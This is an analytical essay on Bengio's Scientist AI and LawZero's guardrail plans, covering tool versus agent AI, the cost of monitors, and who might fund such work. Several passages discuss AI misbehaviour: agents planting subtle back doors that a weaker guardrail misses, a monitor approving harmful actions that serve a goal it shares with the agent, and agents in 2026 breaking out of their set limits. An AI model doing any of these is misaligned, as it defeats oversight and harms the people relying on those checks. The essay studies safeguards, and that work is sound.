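The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems limited to giving answers would lose to systems that act. Part of his argument is economic. If a person must spend a minute approving each step of a 500-step task, the approvals take more than eight hours of their attention, while an agent can continue without waiting for approval.

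The other part is that agents should be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which tools to use, and a system that learns to make these choices well should get better even at answering questions. On this view, a company that wanted only a good predictor would still have a reason to make it agentic.

Bengio's answer separates two problems. One is to make the best prediction from the information available, and the other is to decide what information to get next. He thinks a good Predictor also helps with the second, because one can use its probabilities to calculate how much an experiment would teach:

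information gain = *H*(result) − average of *H*(result | theory),

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits and the average weights each theory by its probability. Imagine two theories that are equally likely. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, while for experiment B the figures are 60% and 40%. A is worth 0.53 bits and B only 0.03. The scaffold could ask the Predictor for these probabilities, check both experiments for possible harm, and run A.

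Bengio and colleagues similarly allow the scaffold to use tools, including searches, databases and simulations. Each tool call must be meant to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and the Predictor may use the result only as context for that question. If a learned component chooses the calls, success in its training should mean a better fit to the posterior.

A scaffold can gather data without rewarding the Predictor for what happens in the world, which answers much of the argument about intelligence. It is less clear that the scaffold would choose experiments and searches as well as an agent that has practised, because calculating the gain from every option takes a lot of computation, and an agent learns shortcuts through practice. The economic argument mostly still holds. A guardrail can replace the person who approves each step, but the complete system is then an agent,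 as Bengio and colleagues accept.

### LawZero's case for parity

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. He argues that it reuses ordinary architectures and data, and that its training resembles pretraining, which already works better than reinforcement learning. These points make a working model plausible, but they don't establish how much extra computing power the new objective needs.

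Claim 4.9 of the formal paper is that a Predictor close to its target can in principle reproduce a language model's next-token predictions. Bengio and colleagues have not verified this for current training methods. Even if the claim is right, it covers only the abilities of a base model, not what agents learn after pretraining.

Bengio's more ambitious claim is that a model that learns causes should cope better with new situations, because surface patterns often change while the mechanisms behind them mostly stay the same. For example, a model might learn to predict rain from the number of umbrellas on the street, and then fail on the day a shop gives umbrellas away. A model that has learned that rain makes people carry umbrellas will not make this mistake. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that there is good scientific evidence for this claim in machine learning.

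Two studies that Transformer describes suggest that ordinary training could be improved. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. But in a later study, models that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly had learned a map full of impossible routes, so accurate prediction does not guarantee a sound model of the world. These results do not show that the Scientist AI objective would produce a sound model, since a Predictor trained on the same directions might learn the same bad map.

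Bengio also expects Scientist AI to reason better than an ordinary model, whose written reasoning can be nonsense that happens to lead to rewarded answers. The Explainer has to break an argument into statements that the Predictor can check one at a time. This is a sensible reason to expect fewer mistakes in long arguments, though the checking may make the system slower.

No one has yet confirmed any of these claims in a large Scientist AI. The evidence on causal learning comes from other systems, and reusing ordinary architectures and recorded experience is still a plan. LawZero's comparisons of small models would test whether Scientist AI can match ordinary pretraining, but they would provide much less evidence on whether it can match an agent.

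### If it were better, would companies already use it?

Wiblin doubted that the method was more capable, because if it were, companies would be putting more money and people into it. Bengio answered that the companies did not really understand it, and admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said, based on conversations with people inside the leading companies, that these companies have the money to try something else, but competition keeps their attention on small improvements to the current approach.

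The lack of investment counts more heavily against Scientist AI if companies would quickly notice a better method. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that Scientist AI is more capable. If there is an 80% chance that companies would have adopted a better method by now, the lack of adoption lowers our estimate to about 5%. If that chance is only 10%, the estimate falls to about 18%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because there is still no large Scientist AI model to look at. Bengio's point about the mathematics has become weaker since LawZero published the formal paper in July 2026, and his point about attention will also become weaker if good experimental results appear and companies still ignore them.

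Investors are funding unusual approaches. Transformer reports that AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's startup, raised over US$1 billion without plans for revenue, and that David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised a similar amount without a product. LeCun wants systems that model the world and act in it, and Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce intelligence without human data. Both are betting that AI needs more experience of acting, which is closer to Gwern's view than to Bengio's.

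Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach has more reason to gamble on a new one, because it has less to lose. A leader that moved 20% of its staff to a project that failed could lose its lead. Bengio found the idea plausible but did not name a company that might do this.

### What a guardrail needs

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing than the agent it monitors because it specialises in predicting harm. When he launched LawZero, however, he said it was really important for the guardrail to be "at least as smart as" the agent, TRT World reported.

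These statements are consistent only if the guardrail has to match the agent's understanding of harm but not its other abilities. This is easy for some actions, since a fairly small model can identify deleting a customer database as dangerous. But if an agent writes a program with a subtle back door, a guardrail that understands software much less well than the agent will probably miss it, so specialisation does little to reduce the ability the guardrail needs in such cases.

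A weaker guardrail can still be valuable if it fails in different ways from the monitors a company already has. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic used its model Mythos to monitor Mythos because other models were less capable. Suppose 5% of an agent's harmful actions serve a goal it shares with such a monitor, and the monitor approves all of those and misses 1% of the rest. It misses about 6% in total. An independent guardrail that misses 15% of both kinds would be a worse replacement, but the two together would miss only about 0.9%, if their mistakes on the second kind are unrelated. An adapted Scientist AI could therefore be useful without closing the capability gap, if adaptation removes the shared goals.

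False alarms are a bigger commercial problem. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful actions and also blocks 1% of the harmless ones stops nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. Bengio wants the guardrail to reject actions when it is uncertain, so a weak Predictor might be safe mainly because it blocks many actions. Companies would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking or switch the guardrail off. A more capable Predictor would let them keep the guardrail strict while interrupting the agent less often.

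Blocking an action is also not always safe. The formal paper assumes that the system has the option of doing nothing when a prediction looks risky. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent instead needs a conservative default action or policy. Waiting for a person may be enough for a model that drafts emails, but doing nothing could cause a blackout if the model controls a power grid, so somebody has to design a safe fallback in advance.

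A guardrail as large as the agent roughly doubles the training cost, but so does a full-sized language model used as a monitor. A Scientist AI should therefore be compared with a monitor of the same size on how much harm each catches. But a company that currently relies on a small classifier would pay the full extra cost.

### What an agent needs

Bengio ultimately wants to build agents on the Predictor. The scaffold would ask how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal. For example, it might get these answers:

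| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4% |
| B | 60% | 0.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.01% |

With a 1% limit on harm, it would choose B. A competitor with no limit would choose A, which is ten percentage points more likely to succeed here. A company that cares only about finishing tasks will notice the difference, while a bank may be glad to accept it.

Asking about every possible action at every step would be slow, so Bengio also plans to train a policy that proposes good actions directly, in the same network as the guardrail. He says such a system would probably need as much computing and as large a network as the best models of its time, which LawZero could not afford. He expects it to take "more years than months".

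This design brings agency back through the scaffold. LawZero regards that as legitimate because the agency would be in code that people can audit. But short, readable code can drive very capable behaviour just by querying a powerful Predictor for the action that works best. A person could check the rule "choose the action most likely to succeed" in a few seconds without learning which actions it will lead to. Bengio says that similar mathematics can extend the safety guarantees to agents, but the July 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

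Someone could also turn a finished Predictor into an ordinary agent. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictive model can easily acquire goals through scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A company with a strong Predictor would have the same commercial reasons to do this that Gwern described for other tools. If reinforcement learning then made the Predictor better at profitable tasks, rules or customers would have to keep the product non-agentic, even if it had matched agents before that training.

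### Who might pay

Companies are the obvious funders of a frontier training run, since they already have the computing power and would benefit from a reliable agent. Wiblin suggested that banks and the military might buy a less capable system if it was less likely to do something disastrous. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such customers, and he expects reliability to matter more to buyers as agents spread. Sales to these customers could fund a guardrail fairly soon, but it is much less certain that they could fund a separate frontier model.

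Even people who worry about AI may prefer cheaper measures. In Wiblin's illustrative example of their reasoning, patching the worst faults in current systems cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a reduction four times as large as that from a method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that the two approaches are not mutually exclusive, and that Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. His reply is persuasive for the next experiments, but a frontier training run would compete with other safety work for the same computing and staff.

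Governments have reasons to pay that do not depend on beating the leading companies. In LawZero's announcement, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, puts Canada's share at C$150 million (about US$108 million) and Germany's at €100 million. Even the low estimate for a frontier-sized Scientist AI run, US$2.3 billion, would require 22 contributions the size of Canada's.

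Bengio would like a coalition of countries to fund the most advanced systems together. He argues that safety is a global public good, and that middle powers with a more reliable technology would have something to bargain with. Wiblin adds that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could hardly beat the largest companies using the same methods, but might have a chance with one those companies are not trying. He also warns that such a coalition could oppress other countries, or that one member could seize control. Bengio proposes to address this with a treaty that includes clear commitments and verification, but negotiating it would take time, and the leading systems would continue to improve meanwhile.

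Regulation could change what companies are willing to pay. If only one company trains an independent guardrail, it bears a cost that its competitors avoid, whereas a legal requirement would impose that cost on all of them. Bengio thinks governments are reluctant to demand strong safety measures because they fear losing the race, and that a working example of a safe and capable system would make them less reluctant. Even a modest demonstration could therefore help create political demand for a larger one.

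### Whether the pauses of 2026 buy time

Several developers slowed down in 2026 after their agents broke out of the limits set for them. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

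Pauses like these do little to close the gap. At 14 index points a year, stopping all frontier progress for two weeks would hold the frontier back by about half a point, and stopping it for six months would hold it back by 7. A pause at one company would have less effect because the others would continue. It could also slow the open models that adaptation depends on, if their developers learn from the leading systems.

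A long pause in reinforcement learning and tool use would help Scientist AI more than these numbers indicate, because it would hold back the kinds of training that Scientist AI mostly leaves out. But pretraining and research on better methods could continue during the pause. If companies use agents to speed up that research, the yearly rise could become steeper once training resumes. Bengio asks companies not to let an untrusted AI design its successors, mainly because it could plant back doors in them. Following this advice would also give slower methods more time.

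The pauses may matter more because they give a company that cannot resume training without better safeguards an immediate reason to try a new guardrail. Bengio hopes that an early guardrail would allow more time to develop the more ambitious design. LawZero had no finished guardrail in 2026, but an adapted model could be ready sooner than one trained from scratch. For a 70-billion-weight Scientist AI trained from scratch, the final run alone would take between four and thirteen months on 4,000 GPUs.
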